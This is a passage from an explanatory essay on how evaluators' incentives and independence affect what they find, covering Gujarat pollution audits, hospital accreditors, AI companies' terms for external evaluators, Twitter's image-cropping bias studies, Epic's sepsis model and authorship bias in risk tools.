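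This experiment is the strongest evidence so far that incentives can cause evaluators to miss failures systematically. The auditors either did not take the samples or did not report what they found, and both problems shrank when the terms changed. All of them were outsiders throughout, so the experiment did not test whether factory staff would have reported more honestly. But it shows that an outsider can be a very poor check when the organisation being inspected controls the outsider's income.

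### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is larger than the legal limit itself (30). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

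The reform did not significantly increase the share of readings within the limit. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the most from an accurate report. The Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

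### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment mostly tested the changes together. It had too few factories to try random assignment, central payment and re-measurement separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. There is some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect, because it started a year later and reported pollution at factories in the reformed system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year may explain the rise.

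The parts of the reform probably also depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher pay and still report falsely. Checks would deter less if factories could still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would keep attracting clients. Copying only one part might therefore achieve much less than a quarter of the reform's effect.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though they counted only some of the cleanup costs. Over more than two years, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

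### Hospital accreditors and government surveyors

American hospitals also allow a comparison between two kinds of outside inspector, although the inspectors' terms were not randomly assigned. To qualify for payment by Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, most hospitals choose and pay a private accreditor to inspect them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, has then sent state surveyors to a sample of the same hospitals. The surveyors are supposed to arrive within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, according to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*.

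CMS summarises the results in a disparity rate. Under the federal definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces, this is the percentage of all sampled inspections in which state surveyors found a serious deficiency and the accreditor had cited nothing comparable. NCHR, an American health research non-profit, cites CMS data on the rate in a comment to the agency. The latest figures it cites are 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals.

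A rate of 46% means that accreditors missed a serious deficiency in 46% of all the hospitals surveyed, not that they missed 46% of serious deficiencies. If state surveyors found serious deficiencies in 60 of 100 hospitals and accreditors missed at least one in 46 of those 60, the rate would be 46%, but accreditors would have missed something in more than three-quarters of the hospitals with a known problem. The rate also excludes deficiencies that accreditors found and state surveyors missed.

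Two equally good inspectors could also produce a high rate. In the opening section's example of two equal teams, there was a 24% chance that the first would miss a given failure and the second would find it. If the same is true of the two inspectors and every hospital has two serious deficiencies, the chance that the first inspector misses at least one that the second finds is 1 − 0.76², or about 42%. The real number of deficiencies per hospital is unknown, so we can't conclude from the 46% alone that the accreditors were biased or unusually careless.

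The kinds of deficiency that accreditors missed are better evidence of a systematic miss. Plunkett reports that the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights continued to dominate the list of missed deficiencies. The problem dates back to at least 2004, when GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* that the main accreditor had failed to identify most of the hospitals where state surveyors then found deficiencies. The accreditor objected that GAO's method was incomplete and did not assess the accreditor's overall performance.

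Conditions can also change between the two visits, so a hospital might pass an honest inspection in March and have a serious problem in April. The federal definition tries to allow for this by counting a deficiency only if it is reasonable to conclude that it existed when the accreditor visited. This is easier to judge for a missing fire wall than for poor hand-washing, so the objection is weaker for many of the physical defects that dominate the list.

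CMS tried to remove the time gap with a pilot in which observers watched accreditors at work and scored them, instead of inspecting the hospital again later. CMS carried out 30 such observations in the 2019 reporting year and put the pilot on hold that August. The American Hospital Association later asked for direct observation, and The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* describes a calculation based on contractors' observations. But accreditors who know that someone is watching may work more carefully than usual. The Gujarat checks avoided this problem because they were unannounced and took place after the auditor had left.

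Accreditors may also have a financial reason to be lenient. NCHR objects that they sell consulting services as well as accreditation. But state surveyors and accreditors differ in training, procedures and who pays them. The hospital data therefore can't isolate the effect of payment in the way the Gujarat experiment could isolate the effect of its package of changes.

### How AI developers pay and publish

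AI developers mostly set the terms under which evaluators work. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers usually give access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They added that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of these evaluations.

OpenAI had published part of its terms two months earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company says it offers all its outside assessors money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. This compensation never depends on the results of an assessment.

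That rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Gujarat's auditors also had to think about their next contract. An evaluator with a fixed fee may still worry that a harsh report will make it lose future work or access to the next model. Declining payment removes the worry about future work but not the worry about access, because an organisation can't study unreleased models without access to them.

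The 2025 terms also required OpenAI to review and approve assessors' publications, which the company said was to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it released required written approval before any publication and counted the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An evaluator who thought the terms were too restrictive might therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to explain why. OpenAI did allow critical work to appear, and says several assessors published their own reports after its review.

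Both companies announced broader publication rights in autumn 2026, as part of new programmes of embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the developer.

| | Right to publish | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | After written approval | Reviews for confidentiality and accuracy |
| Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | METR publishes its own conclusions | Can require some redactions, but has no veto |
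| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, November 2026 | Assessors publish independently | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited publication rights.

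A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. The agreements also let assessors say more about their working conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of its four-month pilot. Transluce set out the conditions of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* before the work began.

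### A report with most of its evidence removed

Anthropic soon used its right to redact. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

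METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which is better than undisclosed editing, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR says that much of that evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have read it differently.

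Such heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted. But the two reports covered different subjects, and information about how a company speeds up its research is probably more valuable to competitors.

### Disputes over independence

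Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators can't be fully independent operationally, because they use Anthropic's equipment and offices and need its permission to be there.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if the independence rules for accountants applied.

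The Gujarat experiment gives this argument only limited support. It shows that the same auditors can report more honestly under different terms, so existing habits and relationships need not determine the result. But it also assigned auditors to factories at random, which broke the commercial tie between them, and the auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, while embedded evaluators may spend months alongside the people whose work they assess.

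*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many members who worry about AI. If evaluators share one outlook, adding more of them may not remove a shared blind spot. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

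OpenAI's programme drew criticism mainly for its narrow scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and welcomes the voluntary programme, but agrees that it falls short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

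### Which Gujarat conditions AI evaluators meet

By the end of 2026, the announced terms for AI evaluators met one of Gujarat's conditions in part and the others hardly at all.

| Gujarat reform | AI evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Not met: each developer agrees terms with evaluators it accepts |
| A central pool paid a fixed fee | Partly met: OpenAI's pay does not depend on results, and some evaluators decline it, but there is no central pool |
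| Colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings | Not met: neither company has announced random repeat assessments |
| Accurate auditors earned more | Not met: neither company has announced pay for accuracy |

The Gujarat findings don't show that AI evaluators falsify their results as the auditors there did. Gujarat had dozens of little-known audit firms competing on price, and their reports went to a regulator that hardly read them. The best-known AI evaluators are few, publish under their own names and would lose much of their value if people stopped trusting them. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in such concentrated markets, but note that it has not reliably kept audits honest in the United States without regulatory oversight.

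Some of the reform would also be hard to copy. The colleges could measure smoke with the same equipment and procedure as the auditors, but two AI evaluators may disagree about what to measure. Random assignment could send a specialist in biological weapons to judge a model's honesty. Embedded evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex audits with high start-up costs.

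Repeat assessments look more practical. A body independent of the developer could pick a few conclusions at random from each evaluator's report and have a second evaluator, with the same confidential access, check them without knowing the first result. This would be especially useful where the developer has redacted the evidence, since the public can't check it. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors and standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable ones. They also urge research into payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

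Honest reports also need consequences to change behavior. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the Board was likely to punish them, and the reform had little effect on the rest. Embedded AI evaluators mostly have to rely on publication to create pressure. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic, despite its redactions, has already prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI.

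## Two deployed algorithms tested again by outsiders

The colleges that checked Gujarat's auditors measured the same pollutants in the same way, so a gap between the two readings was fairly easy to interpret. People who retest an algorithm often measure something different from what its maker measured, which makes a worse result harder to explain. This happened with the software Twitter used to crop pictures and with a model that warns American hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In both cases, outsiders reported problems that the makers' own tests had not shown.

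### How Twitter's software chose a crop

Twitter (now X) showed a preview of each picture in users' feeds. Because pictures come in many shapes, software chose which part to show, using a saliency model that predicts where in a picture people will look. *Image Cropping on Twitter*, by three Twitter employees (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), describes the steps.

The model lays a grid over the picture and gives each point a score. The software then trims either the width or the height in a way meant to keep the highest-scoring point in the frame. If the scores are almost the same on the left and right, it crops around the centre instead.

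The preview depends only on the highest-scoring point. Suppose one face in a group photo scores 0.51 and another 0.50. If the preview can't fit both, it shows the first face every time. The scores of people in the same photo usually differ only slightly, so this rule can turn a tiny preference in the model into a complete one in the preview. Yee and colleagues call this effect argmax bias.

### From complaints to an internal study

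In September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that users began testing the software with their own pictures. One picture contained both Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell. Other users complained that the software cropped pictures of women to their bodies instead of their heads.

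Twitter replied that its own testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020). In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company acknowledged that it should have published its method when it introduced the software, so outsiders could check it.

The users' examples could not settle the matter either, because people share the most striking crops and a single picture can't show a pattern. One user ran a more careful experiment, with 92 trials that paired lighter- and darker-skinned faces on a plain white background, and the software favoured the Black faces.

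Yee and colleagues then built a much larger test. They collected photos of celebrities whose gender and ethnic group were recorded in Wikidata, a public database, and formed four groups: 621 photos of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. They compared each of the six pairs of groups 10,000 times, each time joining one random photo from each group side by side and noting which photo contained the highest-scoring point. If the model treated two groups equally, each group's photo would contain that point about 50% of the time.

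The model strongly favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. When a white woman appeared beside a Black man, the model chose the woman 63.5% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, it also chose Asian people over Black people 62% of the time and over white people 60% of the time.

The main results had a margin of error of one percentage point, but this accounts only for the random pairing of photos, not for which photos were chosen. The 10,000 pairings reused the same 213 pictures of white women many times, so the results are precise for this collection of celebrities but less certain for the pictures people post.

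The preference by race also depended on what else was in the image. When the researchers scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women shrank. The researchers suspect that the model responds to contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. Contrast would also explain why the user's experiment on a white background gave the opposite result, though they call this explanation speculative.

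The test did not confirm the complaint about women's bodies. In 100 photos of each gender, chosen because they were likely to show more than the head, at most three crops per gender missed the head. The cause was usually something like the number on a sports shirt, and the pattern was the same for men and women. A sample of this size could easily miss a rare problem.

Users evidently noticed something that Twitter's first tests had missed, but Twitter's staff were able to measure it when they looked again, so the outsiders' main contribution was to prompt the second look. Yee and colleagues concluded that no fairness measure could capture every harm from cropping, and they recommended letting users decide. In May 2021, Twitter began showing photos of standard shapes uncropped on phones. Its post *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* described cropping as a function "best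 performed by people using our products".

### A contest for other harms

That summer, Twitter invited outsiders to examine the same model in what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. The contest paid for evidence of social harm rather than the security flaws that browser bounties cover. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team led the contest, which insiders planned and built in about four weeks. Twitter shared the model and the cropping code and gave entrants one week (Twitter, 2021). Prizes totaled $7,000, including $3,500 for first place, according to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*.

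The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that beauty filters could raise a face's score. This exposed preferences for certain body weights, ages and skin colours, as The Next Web (2021) reports. The team HALT AI came second with evidence that the software sometimes cropped out people with grey hair, dark skin or wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, who came third, used memes in two languages to show that the software favoured Latin script over Arabic. Vincenzo di Cicco, who won a separate prize for innovation, found that it favoured emoji with lighter skin.

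| Prizewinning finding | Had the internal study tested for it? |
|---|---|
| Preference by body weight and age | No |
| Cropping out people with dark skin | Partly, by comparing racial groups |
| Cropping out people with grey hair | No |
| Cropping out wheelchair users | No |
| Preference for Latin over Arabic script | No |
| Preference for lighter-skinned emoji | No |

Almost all the new findings were in categories that Yee and colleagues had not tested. This suggests that the entrants looked in different places, but it is only weak evidence that they were better at looking. The internal method would have worked for age too, if the researchers had paired photos of older and younger people. They used the labels that were plentiful in their database, and few databases record who uses a wheelchair. Kulynych's approach didn't need labels, because it involved altering a face and scoring it again.

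Twitter also pushed entrants toward new categories by asking for harms "beyond what we identified ourselves". Another report on race and gender would have been less likely to win a prize. In the earlier code-review experiment, instructions alone had a large effect. A second team of Twitter employees given the same week and instructions might also have thought of age and disability, but nobody ran that comparison.

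The Arabic finding is the best evidence for diversity as an explanation. Someone who reads only English may never think to test a meme in two scripts. Still, it is a single entry, and a company with users worldwide could have asked Arabic speakers on its staff or hired some.

In a post that Machine Learning Times reprinted, Twitter went further and said the results confirmed its hypothesis that "we can't solve these challenges alone". The contest was a poor test of that hypothesis, because almost any valid entry would have counted in its favour.

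Insiders also deserve some of the credit for what the entrants found. They came up with the contest, published the code and asked entrants to look for harms that insiders had overlooked. By then Twitter had started to abandon automatic cropping, so bad news did the company relatively little damage. A company whose main product depends on the model under test has more to lose from such a contest.

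### A sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan

The second algorithm, the Epic Sepsis Model, was still in daily use when outsiders tested it. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems used the company's record-keeping software in 2021. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses a patient's records to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

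Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, was not one of the three, but it used Epic's software, so its researchers were testing a product their employer had bought. Unlike Epic, they had full records of how the model's warnings compared with what happened to Michigan's patients.

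In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks patients. Take one random stay with sepsis and one without. If S1 is the model's score for the first and S0 its score for the second,

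AUC = P(S1 > S0) + ½ × P(S1 = S0)

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC of 0.63 means that it ranked the patient with sepsis above the patient without it in 63% of pairs, counting each tie as half. The AUC doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold or on how common sepsis is, so it gives little indication of how many alerts will be false.

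Michigan set its alert at a score of 6. At that level the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Doctors had often noticed the patients whom the model flagged. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway, which leaves 183 whom it might have helped. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients it missed also received timely antibiotics. By these figures, the model caught about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated in time, but only about 21% of the others, who most needed a second opinion.

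### The same model at 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Wong, Otles and colleagues relied on public-health criteria and diagnoses backed by clinical signs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

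Timing can change the result even more. The model used antibiotics as an input, so an order for antibiotics could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain part of the answer it is meant to predict. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured its effect at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospital stays and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

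| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Before those orders, the model did no better than chance. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so leakage from those orders doesn't explain all of the decline. The simple model probably fell in part because hospitals have less information about a patient early in the stay.

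One outside team, with one model at one hospital, could therefore obtain an AUC above Epic's range or far below it. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures could come entirely from the choice of what to count, rather than from dishonesty or lack of skill, although we can't tell from the available figures how much each choice contributed. If so, more testing would not have corrected Epic's error, because its definition of success included patients whom doctors had already recognised. That fits the opening section's idea of a systematic miss better than an overlooked bug does.

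The choice of hospital mattered too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A large academic hospital such as Michigan's treats many complicated cases.

### Epic's reply and the second version

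Epic rejected the 2021 study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic complained the researchers took a hypothetical approach without the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, and that the researchers had picked a threshold that "casts a wide net".

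The objection about the threshold is weak. Changing the threshold can't change the AUC, and a higher one that flagged fewer patients would have missed more than 67% of the cases. Kamran and colleagues note that Michigan's setting was within the range that Epic recommended. The 183 patients matter, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one (6,971 / 183). The point about tuning is more reasonable, because the 2021 study didn't show how a version adapted to Michigan would have performed.

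Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, learns from a standard clinical definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3), and can be retrained on a hospital's own records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. This time outsiders largely agreed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and did better than the old one at every site. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors appeared to recognise sepsis.

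In the same study, the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, so at the best site it did as well as Epic originally said. A single outside validation can therefore be as unrepresentative as a developer's own.

The agreement on the second version suggests that much of the earlier dispute was about definitions, since the gap closed after Epic adopted a definition that outside researchers also use. But the model and its training changed at the same time, and Epic knew by then that hospitals would check its figures.

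A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. When the alert was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients in the four health systems had sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) question the usual way of calculating the AUC. Most studies, internal and external, use only the highest score from each hospital stay. Patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, so the model has less time to give them a high score by mistake.

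Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. With the usual method, they got an AUC of 0.86. They then checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and the AUC fell to 0.62. The number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. When they also silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, the AUC was 0.53. If they are right, Epic and most of its outside critics had shared an assumption that made the model look more accurate than it was.

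The definition of sepsis also affects a model's score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared common definitions at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The same locally trained model scored 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under the three definitions.

The Tufts result also weakens the argument that poor results come from a lack of tuning, at least for the second version. Tufts used Epic's general model without retraining it and got 0.86, within the range of the four systems that had retrained theirs. The hospitals differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

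Hospitals have been slow to act on the outside findings. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Do authors get better results from their own tools?

Epic is one company, and the gap between its reported accuracy and what outsiders found may have been unusually large. To look for a general pattern, *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) reviewed nine tools that psychiatrists, prisons and courts use to judge whether someone is likely to be violent or commit another crime. The data covered 30,165 people in 104 samples. In 12 of those samples, a designer of the tool was also an author of the study.

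They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares people who went on to offend with people who didn't:

DOR = (offenders flagged / offenders missed) / (non-offenders flagged / non-offenders cleared)

A tool that predicts no better than chance has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool wrongly flags half of the people who never offend, a ratio of 6.22 means it correctly flags about 86% of those who do, and a ratio of 3.08 means about 75%.

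The difference was statistically significant when the researchers counted people at moderate risk as flagged (p = 0.02), but not when they counted only those at high risk (p = 0.31). The two sets of studies also tested different sets of tools, which makes the finding less certain. Two of the nine tools supplied 32 of the 92 independent samples but none of the designers' samples, and one of those two was originally a personality measure.

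Half of the designers' samples, but only 28% of the independent ones, came from tools that leave the final rating to a clinician. Those tools did better than the others in the independent samples as well. Within each type of tool, designers still reported higher accuracy by a factor of roughly two, but there were too few samples to rule out chance.

If the effect is real, bias is one explanation. Designers can earn money from manuals, training and work as expert witnesses, and they may leave disappointing studies unpublished. None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed this financial interest, although 6 of the 16 journals involved asked authors to disclose conflicts.

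The other explanation is that designers implement their tool better. They know how to use it, may train assessors more carefully, and may test it on people similar to those they designed it for. The review found no sign that training or agreement between assessors explained the gap, but this was a weak test because assessors were reported to have been trained in only 37 of the 104 samples.

The designers' results were also very consistent, while the independent results varied widely. Careful use of a tool would produce that pattern, but so would routinely leaving bad results unpublished.

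Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether authorship bias exists. One found it, and two did not. The same bias may have affected those two, since one was written by co-authors of two of the tools and the other was a master's thesis supervised by designers of similar tools.

A hospital or court choosing a tool often doesn't need to know why the designers report better results than independent researchers do. Its own staff will use the tool without the designers' help, so the independent results are usually the better guide to how the tool will perform there. The cause matters more to people trying to improve evaluations, and an experiment could help identify it. Independent researchers would preregister and run a study in which the designers train the assessors at a randomly chosen half of the sites. Higher accuracy at those sites would be evidence that better implementation explains the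 designers' published results. If both groups of sites were equally accurate, bias would become the more likely explanation.

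## Harms that AI developers seldom test for

The designers of violence-risk tools at least published results that independent researchers could compare with their own. Developers of large AI models often publish nothing about a model's effects on society, which leaves outsiders no internal results to compare with theirs. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much detail developers and outsiders had published on seven such effects. Outsiders scored much higher, but much of the gap comes from how the study scored missing information.

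### Seven topics, scored from 0 to 3

The researchers collected 186 reports, such as system cards and technical papers, that developers released with new models, and 248 sources that appeared later. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources. Developers produced the other 37, and in 20 of those they tested competitors' models as well as their own.

For each topic, a source scored 0 if it mentioned no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test and put the result in context. The scoring seems fairly reliable, since pairs of volunteers who independently scored the same 390 items agreed exactly on 85% of them.

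| Topic | Release reports that scored 0 | Scores from outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

There are more outside scores than outside sources because one source can test many models.

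First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The gap remained on six of the seven topics after adjusting for the developer, its country and the year. Depending on the topic, the odds of reaching any given score were about 9 to 106 times lower for first-party reports. Working conditions could not be compared because no third-party evaluation had a score for them.

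Developers and outsiders both gave most attention to sensitive content, such as hate speech and culturally offensive images, so outsiders did not simply concentrate on what developers had left out. Developers reported on this topic more often than on any other, and it supplied 51% of the outside scores, although the researchers also used broader search terms for it than for most other topics. Outsiders tested popular American models most and Chinese ones next, so less prominent models received little attention from anyone.

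Developers' reporting has also declined. The study's quarterly figures imply that release reports' average score on environmental cost fell from about 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025, and their average score on bias fell from about 0.9 to 0.6. The 2022 figures cover only 17 releases, and the mix of developers changed, but Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines within companies. Meta described its bias tests in some detail for its early OPT and Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

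In the last quarter of the study, the average for bias reporting rose against this trend, from 0.32 to 1.09, while the average for environmental cost stayed near its low point. That quarter had only 11 releases, so it is too early to call the rise a recovery.

### What the averages compare

The scores measure how much detail people published, not how many problems they found or how good their tests were. A careful outside study that found no bias would score 3, while a developer that found a serious bias and fixed it without telling anyone would score 0. The study therefore shows how often developers fail to report tests for these harms, not how often they fail to run them.

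Developers and outsiders also entered the sample in different ways. The researchers scored every release report on all seven topics, giving a 0 for any topic it did not cover. They found most outside sources by searching for peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards on those topics, so these sources were included because they had evaluated something, and an academic who had published nothing about bias did not receive a 0.

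A simple formula shows how much this matters:

average score = share of topics covered × average score on the topics covered

The study's figures imply that release reports covered 33% of the topics and averaged about 1.7 on those, for an overall average of 0.56 (0.33 × 1.7). For outsiders, the share covered is 100% by design. The published first-party average of 0.77 is higher than 0.56 because it also includes evaluations that developers published after release. These evaluations entered the sample in much the same way as the outsiders' work, and the figures imply that they averaged roughly 2.

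Where both sides had published something, the gap is therefore less than one point, instead of almost two. Part of the remaining gap probably exists because reviewers at scientific journals and conferences expect authors to explain their methods, while a company can publish a launch report with as little explanation as it likes.

Outside researchers also have more time, because they can publish a year after a model launches, while the developer's release report is due on launch day. Some developers fill gaps later. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published its own results on the model's fairness a year and a half later. Late results are better than none, but they don't help customers who have already chosen a model.

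Reuel and colleagues also left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, because those mostly cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. The results therefore don't measure whether developers neglect safety testing in general, since a company could have a large team working on biological weapons and still score 0 on all seven topics.

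The zeros still matter to people choosing a model, since they can't use unpublished tests. For bias and unequal performance, outside studies often provide the only detailed evidence. But we can't infer from a study of published detail whether the developer's own staff, if they had looked, would have found less than outsiders did.

Only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from, how much computing power it used, or what it paid the people who labelled its data. On financial cost, outside evaluations scored only about 1 on average, while developers who reported anything scored about 1.2. More outside testing on these topics would achieve little unless companies disclosed more.

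### Why developers stay silent

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people about the reasons. Seven worked at companies or non-profits that build or evaluate models, and three at universities or a civil society group.

One company employee said evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. The employee also said bias received reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that the company downplayed it in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing rather than look bad. A university researcher thought companies focused on toxic content because they already listed it as a risk to their reputation, while bias and unequal performance seemed less likely to embarrass them.

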